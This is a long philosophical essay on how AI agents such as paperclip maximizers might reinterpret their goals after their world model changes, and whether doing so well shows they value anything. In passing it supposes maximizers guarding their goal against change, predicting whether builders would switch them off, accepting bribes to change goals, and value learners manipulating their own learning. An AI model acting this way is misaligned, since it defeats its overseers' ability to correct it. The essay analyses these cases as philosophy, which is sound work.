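In the 2016 draft, Petersen looks for the missing considerations in the agent's past. Software can copy and rewrite itself so easily that a maximizer planning ahead would treat any successor with its goal much as it treats its own future self. He argues that coherence should also make it look back to its builders. It would work out why they wanted paperclips and decide to make useful ones. Because there is no sharp line between its builders' goals and other people's, it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which he thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical in this way at about 30 per cent.

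The step backwards is hard to justify. A maximizer has a reason to care what its successors want, because that affects how many paperclips they will make, but it has no similar reason to adopt its builders' purposes. It could find out exactly why they wanted paperclips and use that knowledge only to predict whether they would try to switch it off.

The 2020 draft doesn't use this argument. Petersen previously considered coherence too formal to be a goal, but now suggests that it is the agent's "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal". This seems to accept one side of Hume's dilemma, since an agent that revises its other goals for the sake of coherence was pursuing coherence all along.

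He adds that no agent could have coherence as its only aim, because it needs other aims to make coherent. He therefore proposes giving a machine several simple aims that it can blend into a complex one. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine rewarded only for smiles might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Petersen's machine would also get rewards for laughter, contented sighs, ecstatic dancing, certain brain scans and much else. To balance these signals, it might have to form the idea that a single thing underlies most of them, and start investigating happiness.

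An agent like this would have more signals to guide it in an ontological crisis than the lamp-holder would. If it could no longer identify smiles in its new model, the other signals might still lead it to happiness. But the signals can conflict, and then the agent has to decide how much each one matters.

### Harvard or Columbia

Petersen illustrates this kind of decision with a story about Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who received a job offer from Harvard. A colleague told him to apply his own theories, and Raiffa is supposed to have protested that this was serious. In fact, he and his wife did score and weigh ten objectives. Petersen imagines a simpler version with three objectives and invents the scores:

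| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

With the first set of weights, Harvard's total is 5 × 7 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 67, which beats Columbia by six points. With the other set, Columbia wins by eight. Columbia also wins on unweighted totals, 20 to 19, but Harvard does better on two of the three objectives.

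Harvard is two points ahead on research, two points ahead on comfort and five points behind on culture. Suppose the weights add up to one and culture has weight k. Harvard then wins if

2(1 − k) > 5k

which means that k must be less than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. It makes no difference how the Raiffas divide the rest between research and comfort. They have to decide only whether culture deserves more than 29 per cent of the weight, and the scores can't answer that. Deciding it is a small piece of specification, because it makes their idea of a good life more definite.

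Setting the weight could be a matter of judgment or more computation. Petersen thinks that if people are biological machines, "some algorithm somewhere" must settle such questions, but he does not think the algorithm is wholly arbitrary. People agonize over these choices because they believe one combination would be better for them and don't know which.

The philosopher Paul Thagard and his colleague Karsten Verbeurgt have described what such an algorithm might look like. They treat the search for coherence as a constraint satisfaction problem, which Petersen compares to planning the tables at a wedding. The planner scores each pair of guests on how well they would get on, then looks for the arrangement with the highest total. Eight guests can be split into two tables of four in only 35 ways, but 40 guests can be divided among five tables of eight in more than 10²² ways. For large problems,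 even a supercomputer can generally only approximate the best answer.

One could give a computer the lamp-holder's problem as a choice between two options. Stopping at the fourth position fits the painter's need for light, and going to the right end fits the fact that the right-end signal has always meant success. The options exclude each other, so the program accepts the one with stronger support. It can do this without any concept of a painter, but somebody has to set the strength of each connection. Another program could set those strengths, but it would need settings of its own.

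After finishing their calculation, the Raiffas committed themselves to the result in every way except formally and waited a week to see how well they slept. If they had slept badly, they would have had a reason to doubt the weights themselves, so they were treating the weights as something they could get wrong.

A machine could do this too. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler describes Margaret Boden's suggestion that an agent is more autonomous the more it can reflect on and modify the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. So an agent that runs on an algorithm may still have a view of what its goal is for. Richardson's account of deliberation relies on what he calls a "sovereign deliberator", but Petersen doubts that there is any such thing if people and AI systems are both machines.

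Specificationists make a good case that people who set such weights are reasoning about what matters. Their argument doesn't show that every agent that arrives at sensible weights has reasoned this way, since a designer could have done the reasoning and built in the result.

### A fixed goal and changing beliefs about it

Another reading of Scrooge is that his final goal never changed and he only learned more about it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes between changing one's final goals and changing one's beliefs about them. He suggests that people often seem happy to let their goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are. He allows that people sometimes change the goals themselves, as when someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake.

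Bostrom later adapted a design by Daniel Dewey for a machine that keeps one final goal and learns about it. As Petersen explains, the machine considers many possible utility functions and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. The right one is whichever meets a value criterion that the designers fix in advance. The machine then values a possible world w at

Û(w) = Σ U(w) × P(U meets the criterion | w)

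where the sum covers all the candidate functions U.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer of this type has two candidate definitions of "paperclip". The first counts everything shaped like a paperclip, and the second counts only clips that can hold paper. It can make either 1,000 clips that are too small to hold anything or 100 ordinary ones. If it gives the first definition a probability of p, the tiny clips are worth 1,000p and the ordinary ones are worth 100, since both definitions count them. It therefore makes the tiny clips when p is above 0.1. If the criterion for the right definition is what its builders meant, learning that they sell office supplies might lower p to 0.01, and it would switch to ordinary clips without any change in the criterion.

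Bostrom's example of a criterion is to realize the values he has written down and put in an envelope. A machine with this goal would study Bostrom and try to guess what he wrote. *Value learners and wireheading*, an online post about Dewey's design, explains that the machine's probability distribution determines which observations can change its utility function. A discovery can lead the machine to a new goal only if the design already treats that discovery as relevant evidence.

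On this account, an agent in an ontological crisis chooses a translation by learning a fact. If the lamp-holder's criterion is to do what its owner wants, it can learn about the painter and stop at the fourth position. It would then understand the point of standing there as something that matters to somebody else, which is how the anthropologist understood the Kumi. This is consistent with the second premise but doesn't support the third.

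The account works only if there is a fact for the machine to find. The envelope has something written in it, but the builders of a paperclip maximizer may never have formed a view about clips that last a second, and there may be nothing else about them that determines what they would say. In that case, the machine can't learn the answer, and someone has to make the goal more specific.

The criterion also has to be written in some ontology, and an agent could lose track of owners and envelopes as easily as the robot lost track of its coins. Fixing the criterion in advance would then only move the crisis from the goal to the criterion. In a footnote, Bostrom says that an agent whose ontology changes might change its representation of its goal to transpose it into the new ontology. That describes the temperature-controlling agent well, but the corridor goal could be transposed in two ways.

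### Letting the old utility function choose

An agent might try to avoid these difficulties by choosing the translation that its current utility function ranks highest, as it would choose any other action. Theorists expect maximizers to handle other proposed changes of goal in this way. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and it will usually make more paperclips if it keeps its present goal, so it does not switch. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this kind of reasoning and concludes that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

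In an ontological crisis, this method goes round in a circle. Let τ be a possible translation. The agent is supposed to choose the τ that maximizes

Σ P(s | the agent adopts τ) × U(s)

where the sum covers the states s that might result. Those states belong to the new ontology, because that is the ontology the agent now believes in. But U gives values only to states of the old ontology. The agent can't calculate any of the terms until it has a translation, which is what it was trying to choose.

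In the corridor with five positions, if the agent assumes a translation in order to get started, that translation scores best by its own measure. If the agent assumes that the right end has all the utility, adopting that translation scores 1, because the agent will go to the fifth position. Adopting the alternative, in which the fourth position has all the utility, scores 0. If the agent assumes the alternative instead, the scores are reversed.

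If the agent went back to its old model and used U there, the two translations would tie. In that model, the right end and the position three steps from the left end are the same place, so both translations would take the agent there and score 1.

The old utility function may help even less when the goal's object doesn't exist. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers an AI whose goal concerns human souls and that discovers there are none. Its old utility function would give it nothing to compare.

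The method can work to some extent if part of the old goal survives. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash a paperclip maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximizer works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it changes its goal. An agent in an ontological crisis might similarly choose a translation because of a bribe, if the bribe were something it still knew how to value. Its reason for the choice would then have nothing to do with the point of the goal. Anyone defending the second premise has to say that this is the wrong kind of reason.

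The agent could also avoid the circle by scoring each translation with the translation's own utilities. Suppose its wheels sometimes slip, so that it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the fourth position and an 80 per cent chance of reaching the fifth. It would then choose the translation that favours the fourth position, because that goal is easier to achieve. This happens to suit the painter, but the robot guarding the door would make the same choice and leave its post.

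Petersen calls this kind of error "thinkful wishing". People may commit it when they decide that the grapes they can't reach are probably sour. The risk is specific to learning values. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning values already has some, and that these can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the learning process.

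### Can an agent outgrow its goal?

If an agent in an ontological crisis can't use its current goal to judge the alternatives, the usual argument that a rational agent will never change its final goal doesn't apply to it. In *Fully autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig rejects that argument more generally because it assumes that what an agent wants is separate from how it understands the world. Totschnig thinks an agent's understanding of the world affects both what its goal means and whether it considers the goal valid.

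Totschnig builds his argument about meaning on Petersen's paperclip questions but rejects an exception that Petersen allowed. Petersen worried that a designer might describe a paperclip so exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, that the machine would have nothing left to learn about its goal. Totschnig replies that exact descriptions also depend on theories. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If the theories behind such terms turn out to be wrong, the machine will have to reinterpret the goal or give it up.

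He asks what we would do with a goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released when things burned. We could read the goal as the people who wrote it understood it, in which case nobody can achieve it. Or we could read it as they would have understood it if they had known modern chemistry, and then we would have to work out what they would have wanted. People have long argued over a similar choice in interpreting constitutions.

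Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand both paperclips and goals. It would know that a goal has authority only because it serves some value, so it would pursue the goal its designers gave it only if that goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognized. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from objective facts, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, but Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever view is right.

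The argument about meaning is the more convincing of the two, because it assumes little more than that the agent keeps learning, and it essentially describes an ontological crisis. But an agent could reinterpret its goal by following a mechanical rule, without reasoning about what matters. The argument about validity would support the second premise better, because it involves the agent asking what its goal is for. But an agent could know that people expect goals to serve values without applying that requirement to itself.

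Häggström makes a similar point against Müller and Cannon, two philosophers who also think that a superintelligence would reflect on its goals. A machine that wanted only to win at Go could work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and still care only about Go. To be sure that morality would change the machine's goal, one would have to show that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that discovering it compels the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Totschnig's argument also requires the agent's conclusions about value to change what it pursues, though it doesn't rely on objective morality alone.

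In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a commentary on Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligence that could not rethink what a paperclip is. But she is not convinced that this proves one couldn't exist. She also expects AI systems to change their goals, but for more ordinary reasons. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so an agent may change its own utility function without foreseeing it. Designers may also build agents that do not strictly maximize expected utility, perhaps because comparing every action takes too long. Such changes would not show that an agent had understood the purpose of its goal.

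Segerdahl (2022) wonders whether the whole discussion depends on projecting human self-images onto future AI. Totschnig complains that other writers model future AI on today's machines, and Segerdahl asks whether it makes sense to look for the right human image to replace that model. His doubt also applies to arguments from Scrooge and the Raiffas, since people start out with many aims and a maximizer may have only one.

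Dennis suggests that a hierarchy of utility functions could give an agent much of the flexibility Totschnig wants. Serving humanity might be at the top, with maximizing paperclips below it, so the agent would start making something else once there were enough paperclips. The hierarchy would also answer many of Petersen's questions, since an agent that made paperclips in order to serve people would have a reason not to count clips that nobody could use. But an ontological crisis could also affect the goal of serving humanity, and the agent would have no higher goal to guide how it reinterpreted that one. Either the agent or its designers would have to judge what serving people now involved.

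## Would coming through the crisis well show that the agent values anything?

According to the third premise of the test, if an agent comes through an ontological crisis by working out what its goal was for, it holds an evaluative stance, so something matters to it. The cases of the dead man's executor and the anthropologist among the Kumi give us reason to doubt this, because both understood the point of something they did not care about.

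But an agent working on its own goal differs from the anthropologist, who can predict what the Kumi will call gopa without acting on the prediction, and from the executor, who may be working for a fee. The agent acts on the translation it has chosen, and nobody pays it to. A defender of the premise could say that valuing a goal is just choosing a translation for the sake of the goal's point and then acting on it for no further reward. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough.

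### Wanting to have a want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want her desire to stay clean to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt calls this second want a second-order volition, and he calls someone who has none a "wanton". A wanton may be good at getting what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traced the capacity for desires about desires to people's ability to step back from their stream of consciousness and attend to what is in it, which he considered more basic than reason or love.

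An ordinary maximizer looks like what Frankfurt calls a wanton, since it wants to keep its utility function only as a means to more paperclips. But in an ontological crisis, that function can't rank its own possible translations, so any preference among them must come from something other than the function. A good translation therefore brings a maximizer closer to Frankfurt's standard than its everyday successes do, since Colthurst's meta-preferences are preferences about which utility function to have.

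However, a desire about desires is still a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should represent the agent better than other desires do. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt later raised a similar question himself, and answered that people have the will they want when they identify wholeheartedly with some of their higher-order desires rather than others. A robot whose designer gave it a liking for smooth utility functions can rank its possible goals, but it may not identify with the ranking. On Frankfurt's account, translating a goal well is therefore partial evidence that the agent values it.

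### Judging a thing good

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. In its example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She wants to do it but gives it no value, not even a small positive value that other considerations outweigh.

Watson explains the difference with the model of decision-making that defines a maximizer, calling the utility of each state of affairs its initial value. He associates Hume with the view that reason only calculates expected utility, which it can do equally well with any initial values. Watson defends a version of the view he associates with Plato, that reason also determines the initial values by judging what is good.

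A maximizer normally needs only Hume's kind of reason, because its utility function supplies the initial values. After an ontological crisis, the new states have no values until something assigns them. If the agent assigns them by judging which translation of its old goal is more worth pursuing, it is using Plato's kind of reason.

But a fixed rule can also assign values, and following one doesn't require judging anything good. People can even translate a want they despise into new concepts. An addict who learns some chemistry might find that two compounds both fit his old idea of the drug. He may work out which one gives the relief he craves and go looking for it, while thinking that nothing about the drug makes it worth having. He has translated his want well, but by Watson's standard he doesn't value the drug.

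Watson adds that what a person wants never shows whether the want comes from her values. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished or because eating is pleasant. Similarly, the translation an agent adopts shows what it now pursues but not why. A good translation is again only partial evidence that the agent values anything, and an observer would learn more from seeing how the agent reached it.

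Watson compares two men who give up sex. One thinks his desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to satisfy them, so he doesn't think he is giving anything up. The other sees some good in sex but more in celibacy, and regards giving up sex as a loss. An agent might feel the same way about rejecting a translation. For example, the family that stopped believing in its ancestors might make peace with the neighbours and still feel that it had given up a kind of loyalty. If an agent continued to regard the rejection as a loss, and tried to preserve what was good about the rejected translation, that would be better evidence of valuing than its choice alone.

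*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson gives no criteria for showing that a person's values are rational, and so has only moved an infinite regress from desires to values. The test does not require rational values, since an agent with foolish values still values something. But an observer could face a similar regress if they tried to prove that one ranking was an evaluation by pointing to another ranking behind it.

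### Being vulnerable to what one values

Watson later decided that he had been wrong to equate valuing something with judging it good. Kubala (2017) explains in *Valuing and Believing Valuable* that a person can believe the Icelandic sagas are valuable without being emotionally invested in them. She can judge any number of things valuable but can value only a limited number.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler therefore requires more than a judgment. In Kubala's summary, someone values a thing for its own sake only if she:

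- believes that it is good, valuable or worthy;
- is susceptible to various emotions about it, depending on the context;
- is disposed to experience those emotions as appropriate;
- is disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action.

A woman who values going to the opera thinks it is worthwhile and tends to give it some priority in her plans. She is also disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, and does not think her disappointment is silly.

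An agent that translates its goal by considering what is worthwhile about it provides some evidence that it meets the first and last of these conditions, but no direct evidence about the two conditions on emotion. On Scheffler's account, a good translation is therefore partial evidence that the agent values something, if the agent might have emotions. If an observer already knows that the agent has no emotions, the translation isn't evidence of valuing, because such an agent can't value anything however well it translates.

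Kubala thinks the first condition is unnecessary. He imagines Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time but gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. Rafael watches the matches, is disappointed when Germany loses the final, and thinks his disappointment is appropriate. He still says no when asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable.

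If Kubala is right, a good translation is weaker evidence of valuing than it would be on Scheffler's account. An agent that can explain what is worthwhile about its goal shows that it meets a condition valuing doesn't require, so the emotional conditions matter more.

### Seeing reasons from one's own standpoint

The third premise is strongest on the account of Sharon Street, the philosopher who worked out Hortense's plans. Street holds that there are no reasons independent of creatures that value things, and that what counts as a reason for a creature depends on the standpoint it already has as a valuer. Valuing also has some logical requirements built into it. Suppose a man claims to have conclusive reason to catch the last ferry and knows he must leave now to catch it, but sees no reason at all to leave. Street would doubt that he really thinks he has a reason to catch it.

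She does not restrict what a creature can value. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reasons to cause suffering, so a paperclip maximizer's strange goal would not disqualify it. The test is whether the agent treats considerations as reasons from its own standpoint. If the lamp-holder stops at the fourth position because it takes the painter's need for light as a reason to stand there, then it values something. On her account, an agent that chose a translation of its goal in that way would also value something.

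This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Street's standard is very close to the definition of an evaluative stance that the test began with. An observer also still has only partial evidence. He sees the robot stop in the right place, and perhaps move when the painter moves her easel, but a designer could produce the same behaviour with a light meter and a simple rule.

### When a machine literally wants something

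On all four accounts, an observer has to infer from the agent's behaviour how it regards its goal. Functionalists think the gap between behaviour and attitude is smaller than it looks. They hold that a state is a desire because of what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, any system with a state that plays this role has the desire, whatever the system is made of.

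Petersen illustrates the idea with a series of paperclip-making machines. Nobody would seriously say that an ordinary machine "wants" to bend wire when it "believes" that wire is coming in. If the wire goes in crooked or the power fails, the machine stops making paperclips and does nothing about it. A better machine detects when it is running low on wire and gets more. It also protects its power supply, experiments with new designs and checks whether they work. Petersen thinks that by the time a machine can coax people into bringing it raw materials, a functionalist should say that it literally wants to make paperclips.

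*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* shows why variety matters here by comparing a thermostat with an animal looking for food. A single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so talk of its desires adds nothing. The animal may dig, climb or give chase, and no single mechanism explains all of these, but they are all ways of getting food.

Dennett uses a thermostat to show how resourcefulness also makes a goal more definite. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states have little to do with heat in particular. Suppose an engineer gives it an eye that can recognize shivering people and enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and it learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. It would now be useless for controlling a train. Dennett thinks that with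 enough additions, only one interpretation of its states will fit in practice, although others will always be possible in principle.

The lamp-holder's goal could become more definite in the same way. Suppose the robot has a light meter pointed at the canvas, changes its own bulb and responds when the painter complains about shadows. "Be at the right end" would then be a poor description of its goal, even before it learned that the corridor had a fifth position.

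### Frogs and metal pellets

A frog will snap at a small metal pellet flying past, much as it snaps at flies. Philosophers have long argued about what the frog takes the pellet to be. The frog has made a mistake if its brain state means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". These interpretations differ in the case of pellets, but nobody could tell them apart in a pond where the only small dark moving things are flies.

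Petersen imagines the frog's surroundings changing so that pellets outnumber flies. A frog that keeps swallowing pellets is not very sensitive to the difference, while one that leaves for a pond with more flies is more plausibly looking for flies. Better senses would also make the frog more sensitive to the difference. If it also had to detect warmth before it snapped, its state could no longer mean just "dark moving spot".

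Kubala recommends a similar test for people. Perhaps Rafael never cared about football and only enjoyed the excitement of a big tournament. We can find out by seeing whether he still watches matches after the tournament ends.

An ontological crisis is a more thorough version of these changes because it alters how the agent represents its surroundings, so it can test a claim about the agent's goal. Before the lamp-holder learns about the fifth position, an observer who thinks it is helping the painter can predict that it will stop at the fourth. *Grokking the intentional stance* says one could require a description of a system's goals to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones, but that these predictions also depend on assumptions about how the system works inside, including its inductive biases. So if the lamp-holder goes to the fifth position, the observer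 may have been wrong about its goal or only about how it generalizes.

### A coin machine in Panama

Sometimes there may be nothing for a changed environment to reveal. Dennett describes an American vending machine that enters a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Someone ships it to Panama, which for some years minted its quarter-balboa on the same blanks as the American quarter, so the machine can't tell the two coins apart. Accepting a quarter-balboa was an error in the United States, but in Panama the error is accepting an American quarter, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

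Dennett asks what Q means the first time the machine accepts a quarter-balboa. If a Panamanian soft-drinks company chose the machine because it could detect those coins, Q means "quarter-balboa". If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing in particular. Dennett thinks that once we know what people are using the machine for, there is no deeper fact about what Q means.

A lamp-holder that has only its old utility function is like the coin machine, because only its owner's purposes make one translation correct.

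Dennett thinks the same can be true of people. In his example, a tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows the tribe some acetylene, and they call it glug too. When they learn chemistry, they will have to decide whether "glug" covers all such gases or only methane. Dennett doubts there was any fact about which they meant before. If he is right, an agent's translation may make its goal definite for the first time, rather than reveal what the goal already was.

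Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and John Searle, think that people's thoughts have meanings of their own, while the states of artefacts only borrow meaning from their makers and users. Dennett replies with a story about a woman who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect her. The robot has to find energy, plan for dangers and make alliances with other robots, and it may take up projects she would have hated. His opponents have to say that the robot only seems to decide and plan. But natural selection built people roughly as machines for preserving genes, so by the same reasoning people's meanings would also be borrowed, and from genes, which don't mean anything themselves.

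Dennett's reply makes it hard to dismiss an agent's goal just because someone designed the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent values the goal. In Watson's terms, a machine that literally wants to make paperclips may be like the addict, who wants a drug he considers worthless. Petersen does not try to show that an agent that wants something also values it. He points out that a superintelligence that behaves as if it valued paperclips would be just as dangerous even if philosophers proved it had no genuine values. He is inclined to think that functionalism also covers other senses of value, but says this is beside his point.

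A functionalist could go further and describe a role for valuing, perhaps by treating Scheffler's four conditions as dispositions that a machine might have. The machine would then have to meet those conditions too, and skill at finding wire would not guarantee that it did.

### Commitment to getting the world right

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that thinking about the world at all takes a kind of commitment, and he thought that talk of roles and resourcefulness leaves this out.

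A surveyor who measures the angles of a very large triangle might find that they add up to slightly more than 180 degrees. This is impossible if the ground is flat, as she assumes. A calculator would accept the figures, but she measures the angles again and then checks her instruments. If the excess remains, she has to give up that assumption. On Haugeland's view, she is thinking about the land, and not just manipulating numbers, because she refuses to tolerate an impossible result and will eventually abandon her own assumptions to make sense of it.

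The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith developed a similar view. He called the kind of calculation computers excel at "reckoning" and contrasted it with "judgment", which requires a thinker to treat her categories as answerable to the world and drop them when they misrepresent it. In 2019 he thought AI systems could only reckon.

If Haugeland and Smith are right, a machine could calculate an excellent translation without anything mattering to it. But their view also gives the third premise some support. An agent that gave up its old ontology because it was committed to getting the world right would already care about the truth, even if it didn't care about its goal, just as a historian can care about describing a war accurately without favouring either side.

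If "commitment" just means caring, it gives an observer nothing new to look for, and saying that calculation lacks it assumes the answer. If it means rejecting impossible results, checking how they arose and revising one's basic assumptions when necessary, an observer can look for it, but engineers can build machines that do all of these things. Haugeland and Smith could accept that such a machine is committed, and a functionalist could then agree with them. If they insisted that something was still missing, they would need to say what it was without repeating that the machine doesn't care.

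Their view does suggest one useful criterion, which is whether the agent avoids what Petersen calls thinkful wishing, or adopting whichever goal is easiest to achieve. Suppose two translations otherwise fit the old goal equally well, but the one that preserves its purpose implies that the agent has been failing for months. An agent that adopts that translation anyway is holding itself to a standard other than its own success. This doesn't prove commitment, since a designer could install a rule against self-serving translations, but fewer mechanical agents would behave this way.

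### How far a pass should move an observer

Say that an agent passes the test if it translates its goal well when the old utility function left more than one serious translation open. After seeing a pass, an observer multiplies the odds he started with by the likelihood ratio:

P(pass | valuer) / P(pass | mechanical agent)

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the figures below are invented. They rest on the assumptions that the observer starts with even odds and that every agent is either a valuer or mechanical.

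| Valuers that pass | Mechanical agents that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of valuing after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | about 53% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | about 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

The observer learns almost nothing if well-built mechanical agents pass 80 per cent of the time, but a lot if they pass only 10 per cent of the time. The middle row could describe a group in which half the mechanical agents have a rule suited to this particular crisis and pass 80 per cent of the time, while the rest pass 10 per cent of the time. The observer could move from the middle row to the bottom one by inspecting the agent and ruling out an installed rule.

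The starting odds also matter. Someone who initially gave the agent only a 1 per cent chance of valuing anything would raise that to about 8 per cent after a pass with a likelihood ratio of nine. Repeating the test helps only if the new crisis is different enough, because a rule that gets an agent through one lengthened corridor will probably get it through another.

### Content, understanding and caring

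Passing the test could show any of three different things, namely that the agent's goal has definite content, that the agent grasps the goal's point, or that it cares about the goal. The lamp-holder with a light meter can have a definite goal even if it only follows a rule. It would show some sign of grasping the goal's point if it also handled cases its designer had not foreseen, for example by turning the lamp away when the glare hid the colours. To care about the goal, it would need whatever else the correct account of valuing requires, such as wholehearted identification or emotional vulnerability.

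The calculation above left out agents that, like the anthropologist, understand a goal without caring about it. Suppose the observer thinks an agent is equally likely to care about the goal, to understand it without caring, or to be mechanical. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that agents of the first two kinds pass the test 90 per cent of the time and mechanical agents pass 10 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the agent understands the goal, whether or not it cares, rises from 67 to about 95 per cent, but the probability that it cares rises only from 33 to about 47 per cent. Passing more such tests can never raise that second figure above 50 per cent, because agents that care and agents that only understand pass equally often.

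To distinguish agents that care about their goal from agents that merely understand it, an observer would need crises that the agents that care handle better. In such a crisis, the correct translation might make the goal much harder to achieve, or the agent might have to notice without prompting that its old goal no longer made sense. If agents that understood without caring passed such a test only 60 per cent of the time, and the other figures stayed the same, a pass would raise the probability that the agent cares to about 56 per cent.

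## Would failing the test show that an agent values nothing?

The test's three premises imply only that an agent that passes values something, so they imply nothing about an agent that fails. But if agents that value something nearly always pass, then one that fails probably values nothing. People are the obvious group to check this on, because they certainly value things and their picture of the world has changed many times.

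### Do people translate their values?

Wei Dai thinks people have mostly avoided the problem that crashed his coin-collecting robot. In a 2012 essay he argued that everyday thinking treats the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of thing, although none of them appears in physics. In this model, pain is like a label on a person, and someone can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

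To confront the crisis fully, people would have to adopt physics as their model and work out which patterns of particles count as pain. Wei Dai thinks they have done neither. They keep their old categories and values, and use physics to make special-purpose corrections when it helps. For example, a doctor can use her knowledge of nerve signals to choose an anaesthetic without deciding which arrangements of matter count as pain. Wei Dai considers this rather clever, but doubts it would still work in a future where people had huge numbers of copies or merged into group minds.

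If he is right, hardly anyone has translated their values into physics, and an observer who took the lack of a translation as a sign that someone values nothing would conclude that people value nothing.

The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example. Wei Dai doubts that this crisis is severe, because a model with gods, people and matter is much like the same model with zero gods. A reader replied by describing a believer for whom no amount of anything else could make up for a slightly higher risk of God's displeasure. Nearly every choice affects that risk a little, so her other preferences almost never affect what she does until she stops believing and has only them to guide her. The crisis may therefore be severe even though her model has lost only one item, because her goals depended on that item.

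Wei Dai also suggested that no principled translation of human values may exist. Evolution assembled people's concepts piecemeal, and people dislike moral arbitrariness, so perhaps no translation would satisfy them. In that case, nihilism might be reasonable. Another reader thought the problem had too many solutions rather than none. Both could be right if there are many translations but no principled way to choose among them.

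One participant in the discussion had a similar experience. After this person stopped believing that the universe had a meaning, they were depressed for about two weeks, which suggests that they still valued something. They then decided that it was enough to care about things because human beings happen to work that way.

### The end of counting coups

*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on AI for usually picking crises whose resolution seems fairly obvious. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear studied a much harder case, that of the Crow, a people of the western United States who gave up their nomadic life under pressure and entered a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century. The philosopher Charles Taylor explains in his New York Review of Books review that hunting buffalo, and fighting other tribes for hunting territory, had determined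 what the Crow admired. A warrior won honour by "counting coups", above all by planting a special stick in the ground before the enemy, after which he had to hold that line or die. According to Lear, the Crow needed an act that forced rivals to recognize their borders, which kept moving as they followed the herds.

Once wars between the tribes ended, nothing anyone did with a stick could be counting coups. Lear uses a restaurant to explain this kind of loss. A customer can't have a buffalo burger if the last buffalo is gone, but once restaurants have disappeared, nothing anyone says could even be an order. The Crow chief Plenty Coups told his biographer that his people's hearts fell to the ground when the buffalo went away, and that "after this nothing happened." Lear takes him to mean that acts could no longer have the significance that had made them events.

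Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear fails to distinguish two kinds of loss. Someone who loses the person he loves can't go back to his old life, but he still understands why he wanted it. Someone who falls out of love may not understand how he ever felt that way, and would be embarrassed to get the other person back. Dreyfus thinks both of Lear's examples are of the first kind, since people can miss restaurants as well as buffalo. According to Taggart (2015), in *Cultural devastation vs. cultural collapse*, Dreyfus adds that a culture that can no longer make sense of itself risks fanaticism or nihilism.

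*Spring, Week 5 Meeting* (2008), a reading group's notes on a talk by Lear, records his answer to a similar worry. If the rulers of a future city abolished marriage, a citizen might remember perfectly well what marriage was but be unable to make sense of himself as married. He would still understand the concept in theory but could not use it to decide how to live. In his *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009), Lear says people easily overlook this kind of breakdown because they think about it in theoretical terms.

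Lear's answer implies that the Crow's position differed somewhat from the coin robot's. They could still say what counting coups was, and they knew that nothing on the reservation qualified. A maximizer in their position would have a well-defined utility function that gave every available action the same score. It would not crash, but it would have no reason to choose one action over another, and its old goal would not help it find a new one.

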